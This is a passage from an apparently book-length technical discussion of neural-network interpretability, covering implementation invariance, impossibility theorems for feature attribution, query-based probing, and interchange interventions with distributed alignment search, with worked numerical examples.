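Sundararajan and colleagues wanted attributions to depend only on the function a network computes. In 2017 they named this requirement implementation invariance: functionally equivalent networks, which give the same output for every input, must receive the same attributions. The appendix of the 2016 paper compares several methods on two such networks, and the 2017 paper gives the formulas for a pair of this kind:

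A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The sums inside the outer ReLU differ between A and B when x₁ is below 1. At (0, 0), for example, the sum is −1 in A and 0 in B. But neither sum is positive for any x₁ below 1, so both networks output 0. When x₁ is 1 or more, the two sums are equal. The outputs therefore agree everywhere.

At a fraction α of the way from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 1), both networks output ReLU(2α − 1), which is 0 up to α = ½. After that, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Integrated gradients therefore attributes 3 × ½ = 1.5 to x₁ and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 to x₂ in both networks.

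DeepLift gives different shares for A and B. It replaces each neuron's gradient with the change in the neuron's output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. In A, the outer sum rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLift halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In B, the sum in the hidden neuron for x₁ rises by 3 and its output rises by 2, which reduces the contribution of x₁ to 2. The outer neuron leaves the contributions unchanged, so the shares are 2 and −1. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute such differences to the fact that the chain rule does not hold for ratios of this kind. The ratios do multiply correctly along a single chain of neurons, because the intermediate changes cancel, but they fail here because the outer neuron combines two inputs.

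Implementation invariance is an advantage if the aim is to explain behaviour. Training may produce network A or network B depending on the random starting weights, and users could not tell which they had because both give the same outputs. It would be odd if the explanation given to a customer depended on those starting weights.

Implementation invariance is also a limitation if the aim is to find the mechanism. When x₂ is 0, the output of both networks starts to rise at x₁ = 1. In B, the hidden neuron for x₁ switches on at that point, while in A that neuron is already active and the output neuron switches on. No method that satisfies implementation invariance can distinguish these two cases. This includes occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients, since they all use only the function the network computes.

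However, a method can violate the axiom without revealing the mechanism. DeepLift's shares for B do not show where the network subtracts the 1. Two older methods, deconvolution networks and guided backpropagation, also depend on the internals, and they get even the behaviour wrong. Both discard negative signals on the way back through a ReLU, so they give x₂ a share of zero in A for every input. Yet for any fixed x₁ above 1, A's output falls as x₂ rises from 0 to x₁ − 1. At the end of the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

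### The lookup table

A and B at least work in similar ways. A table that lists every possible input image with the scores Inception gives it would work very differently. If each of the 150,528 input numbers can take 256 values, the table needs 256 to the power of 150,528 rows, a number with more than 362,000 digits, so nobody could build it. But if it existed, it would give the same scores as Inception for every darkened copy of the camera photograph and every copy with a region blacked out. The table would have no gradients, but changing one pixel by one level of brightness would change its scores exactly as it changes Inception's.

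The 2016 description of a network that recognises distinctive patterns and then refines its prediction would fit the lookup table's responses as well as it fits Inception's. But it would misdescribe how the table works, because the table only finds a row and reads it out. So the responses can't be what makes the description true of Inception.

An investigator knows that Inception isn't a lookup table, because it has far too few weights to store an answer for every image. But this knowledge didn't come from the queries. This raises the question of how much queries can reveal to someone who already knows what type of network they are studying.

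A ReLU network's responses can sometimes reveal nearly everything about its internals. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that one can often recover the architecture, weights and biases from outputs alone. A ReLU network's output consists of linear pieces that meet where some neuron switches on or off. The method uses queries to trace these boundaries, then works out the weights between the corresponding neurons from how the boundaries cross and bend. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) gives conditions under which the function fixes the weights completely, apart from reordering and rescaling the neurons.

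Networks A and B show why conditions are necessary. The hidden neuron for x₁ in A switches on at x₁ = 0, but the network's output is 0 on both sides of that point, so no query can detect the switch. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that nearly every architecture has some range of weights that can be determined from the network's function. It also constructs networks with no removable neurons that compute the same function as others whose weights differ by more than reordering and rescaling.

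Outputs can therefore sometimes reveal internals. But this does little to help the 2016 argument, which was meant to avoid reading weights. Someone who has recovered a million weights by querying still has to read them, which is the difficulty premise 1 describes. Experiments that swap activations inside the network test claims about mechanism more directly.

### The same credit, the opposite behaviour

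Credit and behaviour can also come apart. Let the baseline be 0 and the example x = 2, and compare two functions:

f(x) = x/2

g(x) = 2x for x up to 1, and 3 − x after that

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the example, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of x | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the example | ½ | −1 |
| Output at 2.1 | 1.05 | 0.9 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the whole change in output from the baseline, which is 1 for both functions. Near the example, however, f rises and g falls as x increases. If x were an applicant's savings and the output a credit score, saving slightly more would raise the score under f and lower it under g, even though the attribution is the same.

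The reverse can happen too. A third function might equal x/2 for x ≥ 1 but rise to 3 as x falls to 0. It is identical to f near the example, but its attribution is 1 − 3 = −2.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone.

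They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know which of two behaviours a network has when feature j varies by up to δ around its value in the example. One behaviour might be rising and the other falling. The user sees only the attributions and applies some rule h, which turns them into a probability of answering "falling". Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all the networks that rise in the specified way, and sensitivity is the lowest among those that fall in the specified way. A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each. Any other fixed probability of answering "falling" also gives a total of 1. The main theorem is that no rule based on the attributions guarantees more:

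specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the interval of width 2δ around the example. A black image meets this condition for any pixel that isn't nearly black. The theorem also assumes that the set of networks considered includes those that show either behaviour inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. The set of ReLU networks of moderate size meets this second condition.

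The proof constructs a rising network and a falling network that have the same attribution, φ, for feature j. Each network is a sum of one-feature functions, so by linearity the attribution of feature j depends only on that feature's function. By completeness, the attribution equals the function's value at the example minus its average over the baseline. The function's behaviour inside the interval is fixed, but we can choose its slope outside the interval so that the baseline average produces φ. The attributions of the other features are also matched, so the rule h receives the same attributions for both networks and outputs "falling" with the same probability p. It is therefore right about the rising network with probability 1 − p and about the falling one with probability p, and these probabilities add up to 1.

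This is a worst-case result, and a user may object that their network wasn't designed to be a worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case, with functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1 and a drawn from a normal distribution. Suppose n is 2 and the baseline values average 0, with an average square of 0.75. The attribution is then a/4 − 1 and the gradient is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between ½ and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

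### The experiments on eight data sets

Experiments provide more relevant evidence about trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular data sets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image data sets. They trained ten networks on each data set from different random starts and tested 20 examples per network. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example, varied one feature by up to 10% of its range, and ran the copies through the network.

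The experiments tested the attributions on two tasks. The first was predicting whether raising the feature would raise the output more than lowering it would. The second was detecting whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters when checking whether a network relies on, say, a watermark on an X-ray. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

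The results for tables are more informative because those tasks were solvable and the complete methods still mostly failed. On images even the plain gradient failed, so those results don't show that completeness was the cause. The 10% range also matters, because Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough change, the plain gradient is enough to answer the sensitivity question perfectly, while complete and linear methods still come with no guarantee.

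This partly rehabilitates the plain gradient, which integrated gradients was meant to replace. The plain gradient gave Sundararajan and colleagues misleading results when they asked what had raised the camera photograph's score above that of a black image, but it is the right tool for finding which pixels would change the score most if nudged slightly. Integrated gradients divides the score's change from the baseline among the input features. The theorem and experiments show that this division is a poor guide to how the network behaves near the example, but not that the division itself is wrong.

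Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. That inference can fail, because a function whose value rises from 0 to 2 and falls back to 0 at the example has an attribution of zero but a steep slope there.

### Asking the question directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating exactly what one wants to know and then querying the network until the answer is clear. For f and g, one extra query at 2.1 shows whether the output has risen or fallen by that point.

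Harder questions need more queries and a limit L on the network's steepness. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ of the example. The user queries n random points in that range and answers yes if any output has moved. This never raises a false alarm. For one feature, the theorem gives the probability of catching a real change as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

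With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the fraction in the formula is 0.4, and five queries give a probability of 92%. When ten features are varied together, the fraction falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90% sensitivity requires roughly 20,000 evaluations, and the formula gives about 22,000.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the region around the largest change is entirely within the search range. If the largest change is in a corner of the range, only 1/1,024 of that region is inside, and the same confidence takes about 22 million queries. The method is practical for one or two features but soon becomes impractical as more are added.

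The remedy supports the 2016 proposal to probe the network with varied inputs, but the theorems weaken the case for adding up the responses. The 2016 paragraph defended the full set of interior gradients, before the paper introduced their sum. For g, the interior gradients are 2 up to x = 1 and −1 from there to the example, so the full set shows that the output is falling at the end. The sum, which is 1, does not show this. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for a record of the responses than for a single score per feature.

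### Guarantees that need extra assumptions

Later work has mostly accepted the theorems and looked for conditions under which explanations are still informative. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use a deliberately weak definition of "informative". They start with all the functions the user considers possible that give the observed output. An explanation is informative if it has an above-zero probability of ruling out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs.

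| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the example | differentiable functions, even with limited steepness | functions whose steepness and curvature are both limited |
| SHAP values | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Some input with a different label | continuous functions and trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
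| The closest input with a different label | none of the classes tested | continuous functions and trees of any depth |

The gradient fails on rich classes of functions because a function can have any gradient at the example and then change slope immediately. Bilodeau and colleagues can still prove a guarantee for the gradient because they let the neighbourhood shrink to suit the function, but a random sample will almost never fall in a neighbourhood that small. The closest input with a different label does better because every input nearer to the example must have the same label as the example. In practice, search programs find a close input but don't guarantee that it is the closest.

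Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation should come with information about how simple the model is. They argue that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being informative is far from enough. Their proofs cover only tabular data.

People often average the sizes of a feature's SHAP values over many examples and discard the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is unsafe. It constructs a function on ring-shaped data for which one feature's SHAP value is zero at every real example, although the output clearly depends on that feature. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the function at points off the ring, where the function's values can be chosen to cancel the feature's effect.

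They fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately, which breaks the links between features, and computing the SHAP values on the shuffled data. If a feature's average absolute SHAP value is then at most ε, some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by a mean squared error below d²ε, where d is the number of features and outputs lie between 0 and 1. With ten features and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1, or a typical error of up to 0.32, so the guarantee is useful only when the average is very small. It also covers the feature's role across the shuffled data as a whole, not its role in a particular example. And it depends on querying the model on unnatural combinations of features, the same inputs that made other methods easy to deceive.

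Other researchers change the method or restrict the model. *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a variance-based local attribution method meant to remove the influence of the model's behaviour far from the example. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that for smooth enough models, any method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity must give results close to gradient times input, and equal to it if the model is linear. The credit assigned to inputs therefore largely agrees with local behaviour in a nearly linear model, but the saturating networks that motivated integrated gradients are far from linear.

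Correlated features also complicate claims about how much each feature contributes to a network's response, because different training runs may rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such correlation no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable across retrained models and complete. An investigator can give up stability when studying one particular network, since the retrained networks do differ, but not when using the ranking to learn which feature matters in the world.

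### Between the queries

The five queries of the one-neuron network at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seemed to show that the output equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1. Strictly, they don't. Adding three neurons to the network can add the term

10 × [ReLU(x − 1.15) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1.25) + ReLU(x − 1.35)]

The added function is zero except between 1.15 and 1.35, where it forms a spike of height 1. The enlarged network gives the same five outputs, but its output at 1.25 is 2 instead of 1. The exact integrated gradients for x = 2 don't change either, because the spike's rise and fall cancel. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) uses such spikes to prove that for any finite set of queries, there are two different ReLU networks with three hidden neurons each that agree on all of them.

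A limit on how steeply the output can change also limits how far it can stray between tested inputs. If the output can't change faster than the input, and it equals 1 at both x = 1 and x = 1.5, then it must stay between 0.75 and 1.25 between those points. The direct method of Bilodeau and colleagues needs such a limit for this reason. An investigator without one is relying on the network being reasonably smooth.

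With many features, even a limit on steepness may not be enough. Bilodeau and colleagues divide the range of each of p features into r pieces, which makes rᵖ cells. However an investigator chooses n queries, and even if each one also returns the gradient, some cell has a probability of at most n/rᵖ of receiving any of them, so a bump in that cell would probably go unnoticed. Halving the range of each of Inception's 150,528 inputs would make 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ cells, a number with more than 45,000 digits. The darkened copies of one photograph, by contrast, lie on a single line, so a modest number of queries can establish the curve along that line fairly well, but very little about the space around it.

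Collecting explanations instead of outputs doesn't avoid the problem. Günther and colleagues prove that where one gradient or set of SHAP values is uninformative, any finite number of them is too. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) reaches a similar result for outsiders who want to check whether a company's explanations are consistent with its decisions. When there are many features, the outsiders can need an impractically large number of queries.

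Random queries do support a weaker conclusion. *Finite Probes Suffice* also proves that if two ReLU networks of a known size agree on enough random inputs, their outputs are very probably close on average over inputs drawn the same way. The networks may still differ on rare inputs. For example, the classifier with the yellow-square trigger could match one without it on the tested inputs if random inputs almost never contain the square.

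## Using pairs of inputs to find variables spread over many neurons

Queries cannot distinguish between networks that give the same output for every input. An investigator who can also change activations can run an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs called the base and the source. The investigator runs the network on the source and records some of its activations, then runs it on the base and replaces the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. The later layers compute as usual. If the copied activations represent a certain quantity, the output should be what the network would give for the base with only that quantity changed to its value in the source.

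This is also commonly called activation patching. Millière and Buckner illustrate it in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* with a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with Paris and "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin. If copying one component's activations from the France run into the Germany run changes the answer to Paris, that component carries information that the model uses. They contrast this with probing, which trains a separate classifier to read a feature off the activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In their analogy, someone who throws block letters into a pond might be able to decode the word from the ripples even though the pond doesn't understand it.

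Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that much early work on explaining networks changed only their inputs. They date the current wave's first experiments, in which researchers changed activations directly, to 2017 and 2018.

### Swapping a partial sum

A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab uses a network with three hidden neurons that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the third separately, and then adds the two values. For the base [1, 3, 5], the partial sum is 4 and the output is 9. For the source [4, 5, 6], the partial sum is 9 and the output is 15. Replacing the 4 with the 9 in the base run should make the output 9 + 5 = 14.

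Suppose we think one hidden neuron stores the partial sum. We copy its activation from the source run into the base run and look at the output. If the neuron stored only the first number, the output would be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, and if it stored only the third, the output would be 10. An output of 14 therefore supports the hypothesis.

One pair is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. If the network does so after all such swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that each variable in the algorithm has the same effects as the part of the network matched to it.

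This method can distinguish networks that querying cannot. For example, networks P and Q both add three numbers correctly, so they give the same output for every input. P has one hidden neuron for the sum of the first two numbers and another for the third. Q has one for the first number and another for the sum of the last two. Copying each of P's neurons in turn from the run on [4, 5, 6] to the run on [1, 3, 5] gives outputs of 14 and 10, while doing the same in Q gives 12 both times.

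Swaps don't distinguish every pair of functionally equivalent networks. In the networks A and B that DeepLift treated differently, each hidden neuron depends on only one input number. Copying a neuron's activation has the same effect as changing that number, so A and B still give the same outputs after a swap.

### A variable that no single neuron holds

In the addition example, we assumed that one neuron holds the partial sum. In the sum-and-difference code, one neuron holds u = a + b and the other holds v = a − b, so neither holds a on its own. Suppose the base input has a = 3 and b = 1, so u = 4 and v = 2, and the source input has a = 7 and b = 2, so u = 9 and v = 5. We want to copy a from the source into the base without changing b.

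| What we copy from the source | u and v | a and b |
|---|---|---|
| u only | 9 and 2 | 5.5 and 3.5 |
| v only | 4 and 5 | 4.5 and −0.5 |
| both neurons | 9 and 5 | 7 and 2 |
| the a-direction only | 8 and 6 | 7 and 1 |

Copying either neuron alone changes both quantities but sets neither to its value in the source. Copying both neurons replaces the whole base with the source. An investigator who copied only whole neurons would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent *a*.

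The last row changes the activations only along the direction that carries a. If r is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] r

The dot product measures how much the source and the base differ along r. In the example, the difference is (5, 3) and r is (1, 1)/√2. The part of the difference along r is (4, 4), and adding it to (4, 2) gives (8, 6).

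### Learning the direction

We could work out r because we knew the code. For trained networks, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search, which learns the direction from pairs of inputs. The investigator writes down an algorithm with named variables and uses it to calculate the correct output after each swap. The search starts from arbitrary directions, makes the swaps in the network, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed.

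Suppose the network in our example outputs 10a + b, which is 31 for the base and 72 for the source. Copying only a from the source should give 71. Swapping along the correct direction, at 45 degrees to the u axis, gives 71, but so does swapping along a wrong direction at about 25 degrees. Another source, with a = 3 and b = 5, rules out the wrong direction. Because a is also 3 in the base, copying it should leave the output at 31, but swapping along the wrong direction gives about 44. The search therefore needs varied pairs, including some in which the variable of interest stays the same while others change.

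Representing a variable may take more than one direction. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, treats the number of directions as a setting to adjust. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses the method to study how models choose pronouns, notes that the standard version requires searching for this number manually.

### The hierarchical-equality experiment

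Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a task from psychology. The input consists of four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is the truth value of

(w = x) = (y = z)

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object is a list of random numbers. The network has three layers and answered perfectly on objects it had not seen in training.

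Perfect answers don't show whether the network compares each pair first. Geiger and colleagues tested three algorithms that solve the task. One computes both equalities as intermediate variables, another computes only the left equality, and the third stores only the identity of the first object. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for the network's first layer. The distributed search used a layer of 16 neurons, with eight directions for each variable.

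| Intermediate variables | Distributed search | Brute-force search over groups of neurons | Whole neurons closest to the learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The results strongly suggest that the network computes both equalities and spreads them over many neurons. Two directions per variable were enough for an accuracy of 0.97. The search scored poorly for the first object's identity, so it doesn't succeed with every hypothesis. But the scores are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the data used for the search and each is the best of three runs. The accuracy for both equalities fell to 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third.

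Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the left-equality variable might be a stored copy of the objects. They searched within its directions for the identity of the first object and reached an accuracy of only 0.51, which is close to guessing. The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". They found directions that seemed to represent whether one word entails the other, with an accuracy of 1.00, but these directions split almost perfectly into one set for each word's identity.

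Copying both words has the same effect on the output as copying the relation between them. The addition network has the same ambiguity if we copy a group of neurons instead of one. Copying a group that stored 4 and 5 separately would also make the network output 14, even though it hadn't yet added them at that point.

### Choosing the hypothesis and the pairs

The investigator has to supply the algorithm, and the search tests only that one. Stanford AI Lab researchers call this a clear limitation, since the number of possible matches between variables and parts of a network is enormous. They used probes and attribution methods such as integrated gradients to narrow the possibilities. Distributed alignment search automates the choice of directions, but the investigator still chooses the variables and the layer.

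The score also depends on which pairs are tested. If a variable has two equally common values, two random inputs share a value half the time, and copying it from one to the other should change nothing. A swap that has no effect would therefore score about 50%. Even a high average can hide systematic failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes recording which pairs of inputs pass and using those results to find groups of inputs that the hypothesis explains well and groups that it doesn't.

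*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a demanding search of this kind for the carried 1 in sums of four-digit numbers, using pairs in which a successful swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the swap gave the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. A search can therefore fail clearly, but this failure doesn't rule out that the models store a carry. The search might have used the wrong layer, or the models might represent the carry in a way that straight directions cannot capture.

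### Activations that no input produces

One objection is that a swap can put the network into a state it never enters on its own. Copying v in the example produced a negative brightness, b = −0.5. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such states are almost unavoidable when researchers swap single neurons. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first neuron's activation from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper also measures unnatural activations in three popular methods, including distributed alignment search.

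This is the problem of off-distribution inputs again, but inside the network. Grant and colleagues demonstrated it with a small circuit that has three hidden neurons and assigns an input to class A if their total is above zero. They took an input from class B and shifted its activations by the average difference between the two classes' activations, which is another common intervention. The circuit then classified the input as A, but only because the shift activated a neuron that stays inactive for every natural input of both classes. The result seemed to confirm an account of how the circuit recognises class A, but it depended on a mechanism that the circuit never uses for natural inputs.

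Grant and colleagues answer their own objection by pointing out that some unnatural states are harmless, because a difference that the later layers ignore cannot affect the output. Whether an unnatural state matters also depends on the claim being made. The route a change takes through the network may not matter for controlling the output, but it does matter for explaining how the network normally works.

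Grant and colleagues propose modifying distributed alignment search to penalise swapped activations that lie far from natural activations with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced this distance without lowering accuracy. On an artificial task, directions trained to minimise the distance also transferred better to new classes than directions trained only on outputs. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller distances reduce the risk of activating hidden routes but don't eliminate it.

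### Several accounts that pass

Even when every swap is natural, more than one algorithm may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They counted 56 ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps that would fit into a network of that depth. They tested only two of these by hand, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching their variables to the network's neurons.

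The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for richer tasks. Apart from small amounts of noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few distinct swaps that a wrong explanation could fail. A network can also store the same variable in two places, in which case both locations are correct. Two different algorithms that both pass are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

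They reply that a pragmatic investigator can accept several accounts as long as each can be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. They add that an investigator who wants the one true account needs stricter tests, such as checking that it covers all of the network's internal states and that every omission is justified.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post, describes a toy network in which several proposed sets of neurons scored the same when activations were copied into them. Copying activations into the rest of the network as well singled out one set, because it tested whether anything outside the set also mattered. But several versions of that set, with different connections between the same neurons, still tied.

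Several scores can also agree and still be wrong. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of candidate circuits, which are parts of a network thought to perform a task. In about 4% of 151,605 comparisons, the circuit that rated better on each of three intervention-based scores did worse on a held-out test of behaviour.

### Searches that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search uses directions that are straight lines, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows maps that bend and stretch the space of activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on such maps, any algorithm can match any network that solves the same task, under fairly weak conditions. The main condition is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a flexible enough map can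 itself do the computation that the investigator credits to the network, by working out the variable's value and choosing new activations that lead to the required output.

Their experiments show that this happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the hierarchical-equality task, flexible maps also removed the drop in accuracy in later layers that Geiger and colleagues had found.

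Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. In the largest model they tested, maps limited to straight directions came close to a perfect score only after training, roughly in step with the model's ability. But some networks may encode quantities in curved ways, which straight directions would miss.

A better safeguard is to test the map on material unlike that used to find it. The flexible maps failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. Another useful control is to run the method on an untrained network with random weights. When Geiger and colleagues did this with their original method, it did no better than guessing on small networks, though its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

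*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the search to straight directions doesn't completely remove the problem. The paper imagines a language model with an extra neuron that has no effect on anything. The neuron's activation, g, is −1 if a sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman. Another quantity, n, controls the verb, so that the model continues with "are" if n is above 0 and "is" if it is below.

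Suppose n is −0.5 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", so the model correctly continues with "is". We use the man sentence as the base and the woman sentence as the source, and swap along the direction halfway between g and n. The two sentences differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along that direction is (1, 1). The swap therefore moves the base from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". This result suggests that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural, although g has no effect when the model runs normally.

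This extends an earlier dispute, which Sutter and colleagues summarise. Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can combine a direction that doesn't affect the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction that doesn't affect later layers doesn't by itself make an explanation false. Sutter and colleagues instead attribute the problem to combining two directions that have no causal connection in the model. The direction that controls the verb can be fully active in normal use, so checking for unnatural activations may not reveal the error.

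The same pattern appeared in a case that researchers had taken seriously. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and one hypothesis is that it stores a carried 1. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Ordinary distributed alignment search hadn't found directions that did this reliably, but a slightly more flexible search, which can also stretch and skew two of the directions, found some that did. However, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer.

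Sutter and colleagues removed these two directions to check whether the model needed them. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random directions. The swap could therefore control the answer through directions the model hardly needed for addition. They caution that language models sometimes compensate for removed parts, so the small loss is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the directions, but not proof.

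## The assumption that the inputs are human-understandable

Premise 4 of the 2016 argument is that the input is human-understandable, so a summary in terms of the input is understandable too. Sundararajan and colleagues give it half a sentence. But someone who wants to use the result of a probe has to make sense of four things:

1. the example under study;
2. each varied version of it;
3. the features in which the investigator states the result;
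4. the properties of the input that the network responds to.

The 2016 paragraph mentions only the example. Understanding it doesn't guarantee any of the rest.

### Photographs, sentences, molecules, tables and transcripts

A person can read "the shareholders claimed more", but not the version an investigator gets by scaling its embeddings to 30%, because 30% of "shareholders" isn't a word. The result is readable again, since each word gets one share, but the reader has to take the scaled inputs in between on trust. Deleting "shareholders" avoids this problem because a person can read the shortened sentence.

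With photographs, the problem arises when people interpret the scores. A darkened photograph is still a photograph, but a single pixel is only a dot of colour, so people can interpret the pixel scores only by viewing them together as a picture. Bright dots in that picture may seem to form a lens, but this is the viewer's interpretation and may be wrong. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) discusses the habit of defending a method by showing that its highlights match human expectations, and gives the 2017 paper on integrated gradients as one example.

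Whether molecular inputs are understandable depends on the reader's expertise. Medicinal chemists can read a list of atom types and bonds, and they can use the result to look for the pharmacophore, the set of features that makes a molecule act on its target. Most entries in the list are zero, so they can also inspect the scores one by one. A layperson would learn very little from the same scores. Even the chemists, who recognised familiar structures in the attributions, have no experience of molecules with half-present atoms.

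Tables often contain engineered columns, which are calculated from other columns. Suppose a lender records an applicant's income as £30,000, her debt as £15,000 and her ratio of debt to income as 0.5. Raising the income to £45,000 and leaving the ratio at 0.5 keeps each column clear, but the row now describes an impossible applicant, because the ratio should be 0.33. Recalculating the ratio makes the row consistent, but then two columns have changed, and either could have affected the output. A column that combines twenty measurements into one number is worse, because even its original value may mean nothing to a person.

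A language model working as an agent can produce a transcript of 200,000 words, which takes more than 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Deleting one sentence is an easy edit to understand, but an investigator who hasn't read the whole transcript doesn't know which sentences are worth deleting, or whether the same instruction appears again a hundred pages later.

| Case | Can a person understand the example? | The varied versions? | The features in the result? |
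|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, darkened | yes | yes | no, if they are single pixels |
| Sentence, embeddings scaled | yes | no | yes |
| Molecule, features scaled | a chemist can | no | a chemist can |
| Loan record, income changed but not the ratio | yes | no | yes |
| Agent transcript, one sentence deleted | not as a whole | only around the edit | yes |

The table leaves out the properties the network responds to, because they depend on the network as well as on the kind of input.

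### Clear features, unclear use

Sundararajan and colleagues think that feature interactions and correlated features, two limits already mentioned, affect every technique that attributes an output to input features. In both cases, a person can understand the features but not how the network uses them.

Suppose x₁ is 1 if a molecule contains a certain atom and x₂ is 1 if it contains a certain bond. The two features interact in the function x₁x₂ but not in (x₁ + x₂)/2. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives each feature a score of ½ for both functions. But removing the atom lowers the first function to 0 and the second only to ½. A chemist can't tell from the scores whether the network's output requires both the atom and the bond, but could find out by running the network without the atom.

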